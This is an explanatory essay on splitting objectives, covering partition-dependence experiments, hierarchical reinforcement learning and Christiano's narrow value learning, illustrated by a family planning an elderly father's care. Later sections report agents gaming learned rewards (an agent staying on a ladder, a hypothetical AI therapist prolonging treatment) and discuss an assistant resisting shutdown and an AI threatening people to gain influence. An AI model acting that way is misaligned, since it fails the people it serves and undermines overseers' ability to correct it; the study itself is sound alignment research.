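The worked example shows how this coordinates shoppers who never speak to each other and have no budgets. Taking logarithms turns the household's formula into a sum, a × log F + (1 − a) × log T, without changing which basket is best. When a shopper has spent £m on food, the next pound adds about a/m to this sum. If a = 0.6 and the planner sets the threshold at 0.01, the food shopper stops when 0.6/m has fallen to 0.01, at £60. The travel shopper stops when 0.4/m has fallen to 0.01, at £40. Together they spend exactly £100.

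The planner doesn't need to know the right threshold in advance. At 0.02, the shoppers would spend £30 and £20 and leave half the money in the account, so the planner would lower the threshold until the total came to £100. A threshold also adapts better than an envelope to what the shoppers find. If the travel shopper finds nothing worth buying this week, the money stays in the account for the others, whereas a shopper with an envelope may well spend it anyway.

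It can be impossible to tell which system a household uses from its purchases alone. In *Revealed cardinal preference*, Sákovics (2012) proves that the two models can explain the same purchases, as long as the value of money can change from one purchase to the next, as a budget can.

But the shoppers have to measure "good" in the same unit. The food shopper used 0.6 × log F and the travel shopper 0.4 × log T, so their weights already included part of the household's tradeoff. If nobody had told them the weights, and they had used log F and log T alone, each would spend £50 at a threshold of 0.02. The household with a = 0.3 would get the same purchases. Leaving out the weights would make food and travel count equally, though the rule dividing the money would look neutral.

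A company can often avoid this difficulty. Its divisions all report their results in money, so head office can tell each of them to invest in any project that returns more than 8 percent. Government departments mostly can't do this; if the American health department of the 1960s had told every bureau to spend up to the same amount per death prevented, its arthritis programs would have received almost nothing. Robot designers do something similar when they assign a value to the way a subtask ends, and somebody has to choose that value too.

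### The same money on a different form

The example so far assumes that the household knew its own a before anyone labelled an envelope. If so, the number of envelopes should not affect how much goes to each kind of spending. Splitting "travel" into "bus" and "train" should turn one envelope of £40 into two of £20 and leave the food money unchanged.

If a planner puts the same amount into every envelope, the budget depends on how the envelopes are labelled. Food gets £33 if the envelopes are for food, bus and train, but £67 if they are for bread, soup and travel. Those amounts are close to the best food budgets for the a = 0.3 and a = 0.6 households, so the planner more or less chooses which household to serve by choosing the labels. Few people follow the equal rule strictly, but experiments show that many lean towards it. Psychologists use the term *partition dependence* for people dividing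 the same resources differently when the same options are grouped differently.

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) asked graduate students how a university should divide its financial aid among applicants from richer and poorer families. One version of the form had five brackets for family incomes up to $75,000 and one for incomes above that. The other had one bracket up to $75,000 and five above. Both versions described the brackets as arbitrary. Students who got the first version gave 95.9 percent of the money to families below $75,000, while those who got the second gave them 47.7 percent.

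Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated this with 121 people, mostly undergraduates, at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. They had some reason to expect a weaker effect there. The university had stopped admitting all students without regard to their ability to pay, and the change had led to protests on campus, so people might have arrived with firm views. The instructions said that participants could give 0 or 100 percent to any bracket. These were the average allocations:

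| Line on the form | Brackets mostly below $75,000 | Share | Brackets mostly above $75,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to $15,000 | 32.6% | up to $75,000 | 49.4% |
| 2 | $15,000–30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000–85,000 | 22.5% |
| 3 | $30,000–45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000–100,000 | 13.7% |
| 4 | $45,000–60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000–120,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | $60,000–75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000–145,000 | 4.7% |
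| 6 | over $75,000 | 5.3% | over $145,000 | 2.2% |

Both groups clearly wanted poorer families to get more, and they gave each line less than the one above it. But they seem to have applied that preference more to the lines on the form than to the incomes. Families above $75,000 got 5.3 percent of the aid on one form and 50.6 percent on the other. Participants had heard that the university would spend $42.6 million on aid, so the difference was about $19 million.

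Xing and colleagues also tested whether participants were treating the form as information, since someone who sees five brackets above $75,000 could reasonably suppose that most applicants come from such families. They showed another 98 people both forms and had them pick one according to the last digit of their student ID number. The effect was still clear, even though these participants could see that chance had decided which brackets they got.

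The charity study by Fox and colleagues is closer to a planner's problem. Participants divided donations among one international fund and four local ones. When all five funds were listed separately, the international fund got 21 percent on average. When participants first divided the money between "international" and "local" and then divided the local share among the four funds, it got 55 percent. An even split at each step would have given it 20 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, so the averages were close to what someone with no opinion about charities would have chosen.

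### Which results held up

Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, ran preregistered replications of three of the original studies online with 607 Americans. The financial aid effect appeared again, at 2.1 standard deviations compared with 3.5 in the original. The charity effect also appeared, but it fell from 1.34 standard deviations to 0.43. The charity comparison is not quite fair, because the new version replaced funds for Durham, the students' own town, with funds for the whole United States. Leonardo Cohen raised this objection in the published review of the plan, PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022).

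Another of the original findings has failed to replicate. Fox and colleagues offered 74 undergraduates four kinds of sweets in three bowls, with two kinds sharing one bowl, and reported that people spread their choices across the bowls as well as the kinds. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, repeated the experiment three times with 300 people in all. Each person took five sweets. If the bowls made no difference, people would take an average of 2.5 sweets from the two bowls that held a single kind. If only the bowls mattered, they would take 3.3. Adults averaged 2.50, 2.59 and 2.49. Children averaged 2.70, but the excess came from five children out of 80 who took five of the same sweet.

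One plausible reason is that most people have chosen sweets often enough to know which ones they like. Fox and colleagues had found that grouping has less influence on people with stronger preferences. If that is the reason, grouping should do the most harm in planning decisions, because most people have almost no practice at weighing a parent's risk of falling against the parent's outings.

But the evidence that knowledge protects people is patchy. Fox and colleagues had participants choose wines from a grouped list and found a weaker grouping effect among those with more wine experience. Li found the grouping effect again but no sign that experience reduced it, and Cohen's review criticised the original analysis for discarding a lot of data. At Wesleyan, students who received financial aid gave slightly more to poorer families, but the form influenced them about as much as it did other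 students.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about why grouping matters. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, attribute its effect to a tendency to divide things evenly. That cannot fully explain it, because grouping also affects people who choose only one thing. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, asked 299 people to make several choices, including which charity should receive a $10 donation. When the form listed three animal charities separately and put three environmental ones together on one line, 85 percent chose an animal charity. When the form listed the environmental charities separately instead, 53 percent did. Across four such choices, the average difference was 36 percentage points. Their later experiments suggest that people take a separate listing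 as a hint about what others usually choose.

Using the list of envelopes as a guide to dividing the money may be sensible when the person who made the list knew what most people want, but it is a mistake when the list came from an accounting system, or from a planner who happened to think of three kinds of safety and one kind of companionship.

### Splitting one objective into several

People who advise on large decisions often use multiattribute utility measurement. The client lists objectives, breaks each into measurable attributes and gives each attribute a weight, and the adviser uses the weights to score the options. These weights play the same part as *a* in the household budget.

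Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether the weights people give objectives depend on how finely the objectives are divided. They kept the same three objectives but described them with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This happened with several ways of asking for the weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options than when people weighted the attributes one by one.

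Suppose Helen's objectives for her father are safety, company and independence. If she had no strong view and weighted every attribute equally, each would get a third of the weight. If the planner then replaced "safety" with "falls", "medicines", "fire" and "getting lost", safety would have four of the six attributes, and so two-thirds of the weight. The planner might have done this only because safety is easier to itemise than company. Wildavsky objected to the choice of headings, but adding detail under an agreed heading can also shift the result.

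Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) dispute the usual reading of these experiments in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*. They show that averages over large groups do not describe individuals, and that such averages tend towards even weights anyway. The splitting effect may therefore be large in some people and absent in others. That would matter a good deal to Helen, but a planner could not use it to predict how much splitting would affect her.

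If the effect is a bias, *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a model for correcting it. The model assumes that people start by giving equal weight to everything at one level of the list, then adjust towards what they really prefer, but not far enough. It uses the weights people state to estimate the weights they would have given with a full adjustment.

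The correction only makes sense if Helen had a preference before she saw the list. If people find out what they value by choosing, as Lindblom thought, there may be no earlier number to recover. A planner can at least test how much the list matters. Helen could divide her £6,000 twice, some weeks apart, first with safety split into four lines and company on one, then with company split into four and safety on one. If safety gets £4,000 the first time and £2,500 the second, the £1,500 difference probably comes more from the form than from what she wants for her father. She can then compare the two answers and decide which one she would defend to Tom.

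## A robot that must choose a door

A household can fill all its envelopes at once, but most work is done in sequence, and how one task ends affects the tasks after it. A carer who gets Helen's father up and dressed by seven has done the job, but may leave him too tired for his club. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem in mazes small enough that anyone can check the answer by counting squares.

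Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a *reward*, and gradually learns which actions bring the largest total reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might meet. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on.

### Splitting the score

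Learning is slow when the reward comes only after a long series of actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (preprint 1999, journal version 2000), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, proposed splitting the work into subtasks. In his method, MAXQ, the programmer lists the subtasks and says when each one ends, and the agent learns each one separately.

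One of Dietterich's examples is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It has to fetch a passenger and deliver them somewhere else. Every action costs 1, and a delivery earns 20. MAXQ splits the score for such a job in two:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here *i* is the larger task, *s* is the present situation and *a* is the subtask the agent does next. V is the reward the agent collects while doing the subtask. C, the *completion function*, is the reward it collects afterwards until the larger task is finished. Q is the sum of V and C.

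Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger, who wants to go seven squares further. Fetching the passenger takes one move and one pickup, so V is −2. Delivering them takes seven moves and a putdown and earns 20, so C is 12 and the total is 10. The agent can learn to fetch passengers without considering where they want to go, and it can use a single learned navigation skill for both fetching and delivering.

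But C covers only what happens before task *i* ends, so later events don't affect the score while the agent is learning that task. This does no harm in the taxi example because fetching can end in only one way, with the passenger in the taxi at the pickup point.

### The nearer door

A robot in Dietterich's maze starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the upper corner of the right one. Two doors connect the rooms. The robot can move north, south or east, and each move carries a penalty of 1. Its first subtask is only to leave the left room, which it can do through either door, and its second is to reach the goal.

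The programmer also gives each possible ending of a subtask a *pseudo-reward*, an extra score that the agent uses only while learning that subtask. In the maze, both doors get 0, so the robot learns to leave by whichever door is nearer.

The rest of the trip takes 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door, so it is worth −2 and −6 respectively. The lower door is better only if reaching it takes over 4 fewer moves than reaching the upper door. It never does, because the 4 extra moves are the climb from the lower door's level to the upper door's. This table gives the moves for a robot that starts right beside the wall. Starting further west adds the same number to both routes.

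| Starting row | Out by lower door | Out by upper door | Whole trip by lower door | Whole trip by upper door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with upper door | 5 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 above lower door | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 above lower door | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 above lower door | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Level with lower door | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The robot chooses the wrong door from the row just above the lower door, a row that Dietterich's lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also highlight. The nearer door saves 2 moves but adds 4 in the next room. One row higher, the doors are equally near. MAXQ breaks ties by a fixed order, and depending on that order, either every trip from this higher row wastes 4 moves or none does. From the lower door's row or any row below it, both routes take equally long.

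The agent can correctly calculate that the whole trip from the row just above the lower door will score −2 − 6 = −8. But it can't get the −6 that the upper door would give, because the programmer supplied only one subtask for leaving the room, and that subtask uses the lower door.

### Two standards for a good policy

Dietterich defines two standards for a policy on a divided task. A policy is *recursively optimal* if it does each subtask in the best way for that subtask, given how it does any smaller subtasks inside it. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the programmer's division of the task earns more total reward. The nearest-door robot is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. A robot that always leaves by the upper door meets the second standard but not the first, because from some squares it does not take the shortest way out.

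Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be poor if the task is divided badly. Zhang (2013), in *Suboptimality in Hierarchical RL*, imagines a programmer who puts a landmark at the lower door and makes the robot go there first. The best policy that fits this division still uses the lower door, however well the robot learns.

MAXQ aims only for recursive optimality, which Dietterich accepts because it lets the agent reuse subtasks without knowing their context. If the goal moves to the bottom of the right-hand room, the best door changes, but a robot that treats the doors as equal has nothing to relearn. It can also ignore the goal's position while learning to leave the room, so it has far fewer situations to learn about.

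Dietterich measured the benefit on a ten-by-ten grid where the agent had to travel between any two squares by way of landmarks. MAXQ learned about three times as fast as a method that did not divide the problem when its subtasks ignored irrelevant information, but much more slowly when they didn't. The undivided method eventually found routes that were only about one move shorter on average.

The loss can also be arbitrarily large. Dietterich imagines a square beside the upper door that carries a large penalty L, and a programmer who has given the lower door such a low score that the robot avoids it. The robot then incurs the penalty on every trip, however large L is.

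Mistakes in the completion tests can be even worse. Suppose the robot can also move west. Since the first subtask ended when the robot left the room, the programmer might naturally declare the second finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, leaves it again and repeats this forever, passing every completion test without ever reaching the goal.

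### Finding the right door values

The robot no longer makes the nearest-door mistake if the programmer scores the upper door −2 and the lower door −6 instead of scoring both 0. From the row just above the lower door, it then compares 2 + 6 for the lower door with 4 + 2 for the upper door and takes the upper one. The robot still needs no other information about the right-hand room, much as the food shopper needed only the amount in the envelope.

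Someone has to find the door values, though, and they change whenever the goal moves. Dean and Lin (1995), in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*, proposed starting with guesses. The robot solves each room using the guesses, calculates what the rest of the trip is worth from each door, replaces the guesses with those values and solves the rooms again. In the two-room maze, the first round gives −2 and −6, and the second corrects the left room. In a building where the robot can pass through the rooms in many orders, changing its policy in one room may change the door values in several others, so it may need many rounds. Dean and Lin's method eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich points out that it is not always faster than solving the original problem undivided, and in practice he left the programmer to guess the values.

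Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe a more compact method that works in many cases. The larger task passes the values of the possible endings down to the subtask. The subtask then has to account only for things that the larger task depends on and the subtask can change. A taxi driver who owns shares, for example, doesn't have to check the stock market at every junction. In their taxi test, an agent that ignored what came after each subtask was a little too willing to take generous passengers to remote places, where it had to look for the next fare.

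They also use the fact that a subtask with only one possible ending needs no ending values. This is useful to anyone drawing up a task list, but such subtasks are rarer than they look. Driving to a given corner has one ending until the programmer adds a fuel gauge, and then the taxi can arrive with a full tank or an empty one. Fitting the rail beside the bath also has more than one ending, because the fitter might leave Helen's father pleased with it or unwilling to let anyone else work in the house.

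A designer can also choose which subtasks take account of what comes after them. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), MAXQ allows this if the designer gives the subtask the relevant information, such as the goal's position. The robot can then learn a different way out for each goal. But it has more to learn, and knowing how to leave the room for one goal may not help with another.

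### When nobody can count the squares

The maze has a known objective, to reach the goal in as few moves as possible, and every door's value follows from that. Two programmers who disagree about whether the lower door is worth −6 can therefore settle it by counting squares. Chess is similar, but its values are much harder to calculate. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning* that a player who cares only about winning can score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and every other position as 0. Whether to give up a queen is then a question about the chances of winning, even if neither player can answer it.

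For an open-ended goal, no one has a score for the whole journey, so the door values can't be calculated from it. Suppose Helen's father breaks his hip, and the hospital's task is to get him well enough to leave. He could go to a care home, which has a bed free on Friday, or back to his own house after five more weeks of rehabilitation. If the hospital counts either as a successful discharge and wants the ward empty, it will send him to the care home, because that is the nearer door.

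To correct this, someone has to say how much better or worse the following years would be after each discharge. This partly requires forecasting how well he will walk and how likely he is to fall again. But Helen and Tom could agree on every forecast and still score the two discharges differently, because they rank safety and independence in opposite orders. Dean and Lin's method would not help them, since each round needs a score for the whole of their father's old age, which they disagree about.

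The split still saves the ward staff a lot of work, because they need only the difference between the two scores to know how many extra weeks of treatment are worth it to get him home. The value judgment has moved to whoever sets the scores. If nobody sets them, the hospital has in effect scored the two discharges as equal, and he goes to the care home even though nobody decided this was better for him.

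In MAXQ a programmer also supplied the list of subtasks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, focuses on agents that find useful subtasks in their own experience. Such agents could take over part of the planner's job, but they still learn by maximising a reward that someone has to supply.

### Mistaking the door for the destination

Since nobody can calculate the scores for an open-ended goal, a developer might try to learn them from people's choices. But the same choice can reflect different goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook more of them. Or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, vegetables are an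 *instrumental goal*, something she wants for the sake of something else, and health is a *terminal goal*, something she wants for itself.

In reinforcement learning, the reward should measure only terminal goals, while the value of a situation also includes what it is likely to lead to. The upper door in the maze has no reward of its own, but it has a high value because the goal is close. People often choose by value, so an agent that takes their choices as evidence about reward will learn a score that mixes the two.

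Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much damage a little mixing can do. The *common state* has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1 per step. From there, the agent can stay indefinitely or move to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M but immediately returns it to the common state.

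Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. In each cycle, an agent that keeps moving spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. The table shows each state's reward and how much higher its value is than the common state's, counting future rewards relative to this average.

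| State | Reward | Value above the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1, but it is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it is one step away. If the agent has learned a score that is 97 percent reward and 3 percent value, the instrumental goal scores about 1.9 and the terminal goal almost exactly 100. The agent collects about 102 points every 102 steps if it keeps moving, or 1 per step. It collects 1.9 per step if it stays at the instrumental goal, so it stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

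Their first theorem shows that the agent in the three-state example will get stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. This holds however small the share of value in the learned score, provided that share does not shrink towards zero. They then consider a common method of learning rewards, which shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. If people actually choose by value, and each clip shows a single step, the method learns only the value, not the reward, even with unlimited data. In the example above, the agent then gets stuck whenever the terminal goal is worth more than about 1.01.

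Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned score, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, collecting points for being about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits such as constant handwashing. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute at first, then for longer. A system that has learned to score short periods of resistance highly might keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient would leave and the points would stop.

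The theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. They expect trouble mainly where an agent can seldom return to what people really want but can easily stay somewhere that leads to it. Van Roy's notes describe a possible remedy, which is to score each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, learning the rewards and values separately. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate them perfectly.

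Their work raises a problem for the idea that an assistant can manage with local preferences. Helen may want her father to do his leg exercises every morning only because she expects them to get him back to his club. If she mentions only the exercises, this sounds like a preference about one task. An assistant that learns the preference without the reason has learned a door value and may treat the exercises as the goal. An overseer can still usefully score a step by what it leads to, because this gives the agent the benefit of the overseer's foresight. But the agent then depends on the overseer's forecast and on the overseer's view of what is worth reaching.

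Bounded tasks offer some protection, because this failure requires an agent that can keep collecting points in the same place. A physiotherapist with a budget for six sessions has to stop after six. The protection is lost if the planner renews the task whenever it goes well. A therapist, human or AI, who books another week of one-minute exercises each time the patient completes a week could pass every weekly completion test for years without curing the patient.

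## Christiano's assistants that learn only narrow preferences

An assistant that comes to value leg exercises for their own sake has mistaken a means for an end, and Marklund and colleagues show how harmful that mistake can be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier proposed building assistants that learn people's means and little else. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* went wrong when nothing stopped it from pursuing a learned means forever, whereas Christiano's assistant would keep going back to the person for guidance. His critics doubted that such an assistant could be very useful without knowing most of what the person cares about.

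### An appointment on Tuesday

Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital, begins with the goal of building an AI system that learns what someone wants and helps them get it. He thinks researchers mean two very different things by this goal.

*Ambitious value learning* means learning a person's preferences about very distant outcomes. If she died tomorrow, the system could go on pursuing her goals. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. It might also spend years on projects she would never have chosen, because it expects them to serve her real aims better.

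In *narrow value learning*, a system learns the goals its user is already pursuing. It might learn that she is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that she wants to fix a bug in a program without introducing new problems. It may correct errors she would recognise, but it does not replace her short-term goals with wildly different ones.

"Tuesday" is a local preference, and the appointment is a bounded task. But both examples also include a condition about everything outside the task. A fix that introduces no new problems, for instance, has to leave the rest of the program working. An assistant can often meet such a condition without knowing anyone's reasons. A shared calendar shows when Tom is busy but not why, and automatic tests fail when a change breaks something. But calendars and tests protect only what someone thought to write down. If Helen's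 father has lunch at his club every Tuesday and never put it in the calendar, the assistant will book the dentist for noon.

Christiano thought the ambitious approach looked very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that there is always a single thing a person wants. An ambitious learner would have to extend these answers to questions about which creatures matter, how to compare futures with different numbers of people, and technologies nobody has foreseen. He did not see how to do this even with unlimited computing power. A narrow learner faces an easier standard. Where someone's preferences are incomplete or inconsistent, it only has to do as well as a human would and make changes that people would reliably call improvements.

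Christiano also raised the main objection to this approach. A clever enough machine will make much better long-term plans than ours, and we will want to use them. Suppose an assistant works out that Helen's father will have to stop driving in three years, and that he will keep his friends only if he moves to a flat beside the club now, while he can still manage the move. Neither Helen nor her father has ever considered this, so an assistant that learns only narrow preferences would keep booking taxis instead of suggesting the move.

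### Getting further with narrow preferences

Christiano nevertheless thought the narrow approach would go further than it first appears, partly because people already pursue some very general goals as means to other ends. They want to stay in control of the AI systems they use, gain resources and influence, and better understand the world and their own wishes. A system could learn goals like these reliably and then pursue them as ingeniously as it can. It would need a sound idea of "meaningful control", but it would not have to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking as circumstances changed. Helen's assistant might build up her £6,000 and keep it within her reach until she knows whether she wants the carer or the taxis.

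That works when waiting does little harm. A civilisation can perhaps gather resources for centuries before deciding what to do with them, but Helen's father is 79. If she saves for three years, he may be too frail for the club by the time she can easily afford the taxis, and she will have lost the choice by waiting.

Resources also differ in what they are good for. Money keeps both of Helen's options open, while a stairlift or a car serves only one. Rohin Shah included Christiano's essay in a series on value learning, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, asked him how a system that had learned only that someone wants dollars would know to stop collecting them if they became worthless. Shah answered that by default it wouldn't, and the user would have to give it more data, though he thought it quite possible that the system could work out when it needed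 some. He expected a good narrow learner to pick up a rough idea of people's final goals, such as that they want to stay alive and would rather be happy than suffer, but not one precise enough to maximise. On this view the assistant still needs a rough idea of what the person ultimately wants, which is more than the appointment example suggests.

Christiano next argues that even if a system cannot infer what Helen wants for the next ten years, it may still learn enough to catch her mistakes when she deliberates, such as counting a cost twice or forgetting what her father told her in March. These mistakes interfere with what she is trying to do at that moment, so the system can spot them without knowing her larger values. Corrected deliberation might even supply a definition of value. According to the Arbital essay, an outcome could count as valuable to the extent that the person would judge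 it so after thinking at length with the help of many advisers and automated tools.

Dai worried that people may also have bad preferences about how to deliberate. Someone might want to become 100 percent certain that God exists before thinking any further. They can't do that now, and may later be glad they couldn't, but an assistant that was eager enough to please might make it possible. Somebody must also choose the advisers and decide when to stop deliberating. Helen would probably reach a different conclusion after a month with a falls clinic than after a month with her father's friends.

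The last argument, *bootstrapping*, comes closest to the hope about decomposition. Christiano thinks that help with short-term goals may be enough if people working with AI assistants can form and carry out very sophisticated plans. Helen could ask how long men of her father's age usually go on driving, then what happens to their friendships afterwards, then which flats near the club have a lift. After a dozen such requests she might arrive at the plan to move him, though no assistant had that plan or knew what she thinks makes a good old age. Helen is now the planner, and the value judgment stays with her. But she will reach this plan only if she asks about friendships. If she asks only about falls, she may choose a care home instead, even if every answer she gets is excellent.

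### Ninety-nine groups against one machine

Christiano applied the argument about general means to humanity as a whole in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose an AI that does not share human goals controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and the people who control the rest are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI on average, so people keep 99 percent. Jessica Taylor had made this argument earlier.

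Christiano's proposal depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If that is true, an assistant can protect people's share of influence over the future without knowing what they want to do with it.

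Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, though he thought it close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. One is that people want other things besides influence. If an AI with 1 percent of all resources devotes everything to the long run, and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the resources devoted to the long run is about 9 percent. Another is that people must stay alive to tell their assistants what to do, while a machine whose only goal is making paperclips can threaten to release a plague. In a later comment sorting the list, Lukas Finnveden noted that it is easier to build both AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check. By the same reasoning, it is easier to build them for "no emergency admissions this year" than for a good old age.

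### What "short-term" means

Dai thought the proposal contained a conflict, because an assistant that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and it will lose to a system that plans very well for the long run. Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "make me money and make sure I stay in control of it", or better still, "acquire influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable."

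Dai pointed out that this was far broader than an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected Christiano was using a vague term to mean very narrow preferences when arguing the assistant would be safe, and much broader ones when arguing it could compete. Christiano said he distinguished "narrow" from "short-term", then found he had used them interchangeably in an earlier essay and apologised for the confusion.

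A commenter, riceissa, tried to clear this up by listing six ways a preference might be short or long, and Christiano said which he meant. The examples in this table are Helen's.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's "short-term preferences-on-reflection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the preference looks | This week's visits | Her father's next ten years | Short |
| What the assistant judges | The next action | A final outcome to steer towards | Short |
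| How much thought lies behind the preference | What Helen says today | What she would say after thinking it through | Long |
| How widely the assistant searches for plans | Obvious options | Options with consequences few would notice | Not part of the definition |
| How the assistant represents its aim | "Whatever Helen wants" | The particular things Helen wants | Not part of the definition |
| How Helen checks a plan | She understands the reasons | She follows a procedure for rating it, with AI help | Not part of the definition |

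The third row most affects how much the assistant has to know. *Preferences-as-elicited* are the preferences a person reports now. *Preferences-on-reflection* are roughly those she would report after thinking well and learning the relevant facts, though Christiano allows that perhaps no particular process of reflection captures what she really prefers. He now uses "narrow" to describe a method of learning values, not a kind of preference.

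He had a good reason for choosing reflection, since people want to stay in control but often can't tell whether they are. Helen may feel in charge of her father's money because she sees a statement every month, even though the assistant has tied most of it up in a ten-year contract. An assistant that went by her reported satisfaction would leave things as they are, so "keep me in control" has to mean control as she would judge it if she understood the contract.

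The drawback is that the assistant must now predict what Helen would think after reflection, and riceissa noted that people often disagree with what they would think after reflection. Dai applied this to *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct an AI system or switch it off. If the system predicts that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when she tries to switch it off. Christiano replied that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where the user would on reflection prefer otherwise, because the system's prediction could be wrong. That seems sensible, and it means taking at least one preference exactly as the user expresses it.

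### Junk food and Thursday afternoons

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found a simpler problem. Even on reflection, most of us like the taste of sweets and junk food, and we avoid them because of their later effects. An assistant that served only our preferences about the near future, however carefully we had reflected on them, would apparently have to keep us supplied with junk food. Extending "the near future" to a hundred years would solve this case, but the same problem would remain for anything we care about beyond that.

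Christiano answered that he instead meant preferences about what happens soon, but that he would rank those events largely by their consequences, including distant ones. He was rarely thinking of things people want in the near future for their own sake. His examples of short-term preferences were control, knowledge and resources, which people want mainly for what they make possible later.

This handles the junk food case, but it concedes a good deal, because a short-term preference of this kind already includes an assessment of what comes later. The score for leaving a room by a particular door in Dietterich's maze similarly includes the value of the rest of the route. When the assessment is of how an old man's life should go, it also includes somebody's values.

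Suppose Helen's father can spend his Thursday afternoons this spring either with a physiotherapist or at the club. Helen and Tom agree that the exercises would cut his chance of a serious fall this year by 2 percentage points, and that the outings would raise the chance that he is still going to the club next year by 10 points. Both count a serious fall as a loss of 100, but Helen counts his still going to the club as a gain of 10, and Tom counts it as a gain of 40.

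| | Worth of physiotherapy | Worth of the club | Choice for Thursdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 2% of 100 = 2 | 10% of 10 = 1 | Physiotherapy |
| Tom | 2% of 100 = 2 | 10% of 40 = 4 | The club |

Helen and Tom differ about Thursdays only because they differ about safety and independence, even though "Helen wants physiotherapy on Thursdays" sounds as narrow a preference as "he hates mornings". An assistant that has learned only Helen's preference will book the right sessions as long as the facts stay the same. But if a new physiotherapist's exercises cut the risk by only half a point, they are worth 0.5 to Helen, less than the club, and she would change her mind. The assistant can't predict this even if it knows all the forecasts, because her first choice shows only that she values the club at less than 20, not whether she values it at more than 5.

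The assistant can ask Helen, and a one-word answer will settle the matter. So an assistant that works from short-term preferences needs either her long-term values or her decision each time something important changes. The assistant also learns a little about her values from each decision. After her second answer, it knows that she values the club at between 5 and 20, and further answers will narrow the range. An assistant that asks often enough ends up learning much of the global tradeoff that it was supposed to do without. But it learns the tradeoff from real choices, which Lindblom thought was the only way officials discovered such tradeoffs.

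### Who gives the verdict

Christiano relies on the person's verdict, but he expects her to have help reaching it. His training proposal, *iterated distillation and amplification*, starts with a person working alongside several copies of an AI assistant. By splitting up hard questions, they can answer more than the person could alone (amplification). Developers then train a new assistant to reach the team's answers directly (distillation). The person gets copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

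Narrow value learning is one possible way to do the distillation, and training on a person's approval is another. Neither is meant to produce an assistant that surpasses its overseer. The amplified team is supposed to devise the plan about the flat, so it seems unfair to object that a narrow learner never could. Christiano agreed that the objection holds for a narrow learner on its own, which he thought would probably not be both aligned and competitive.

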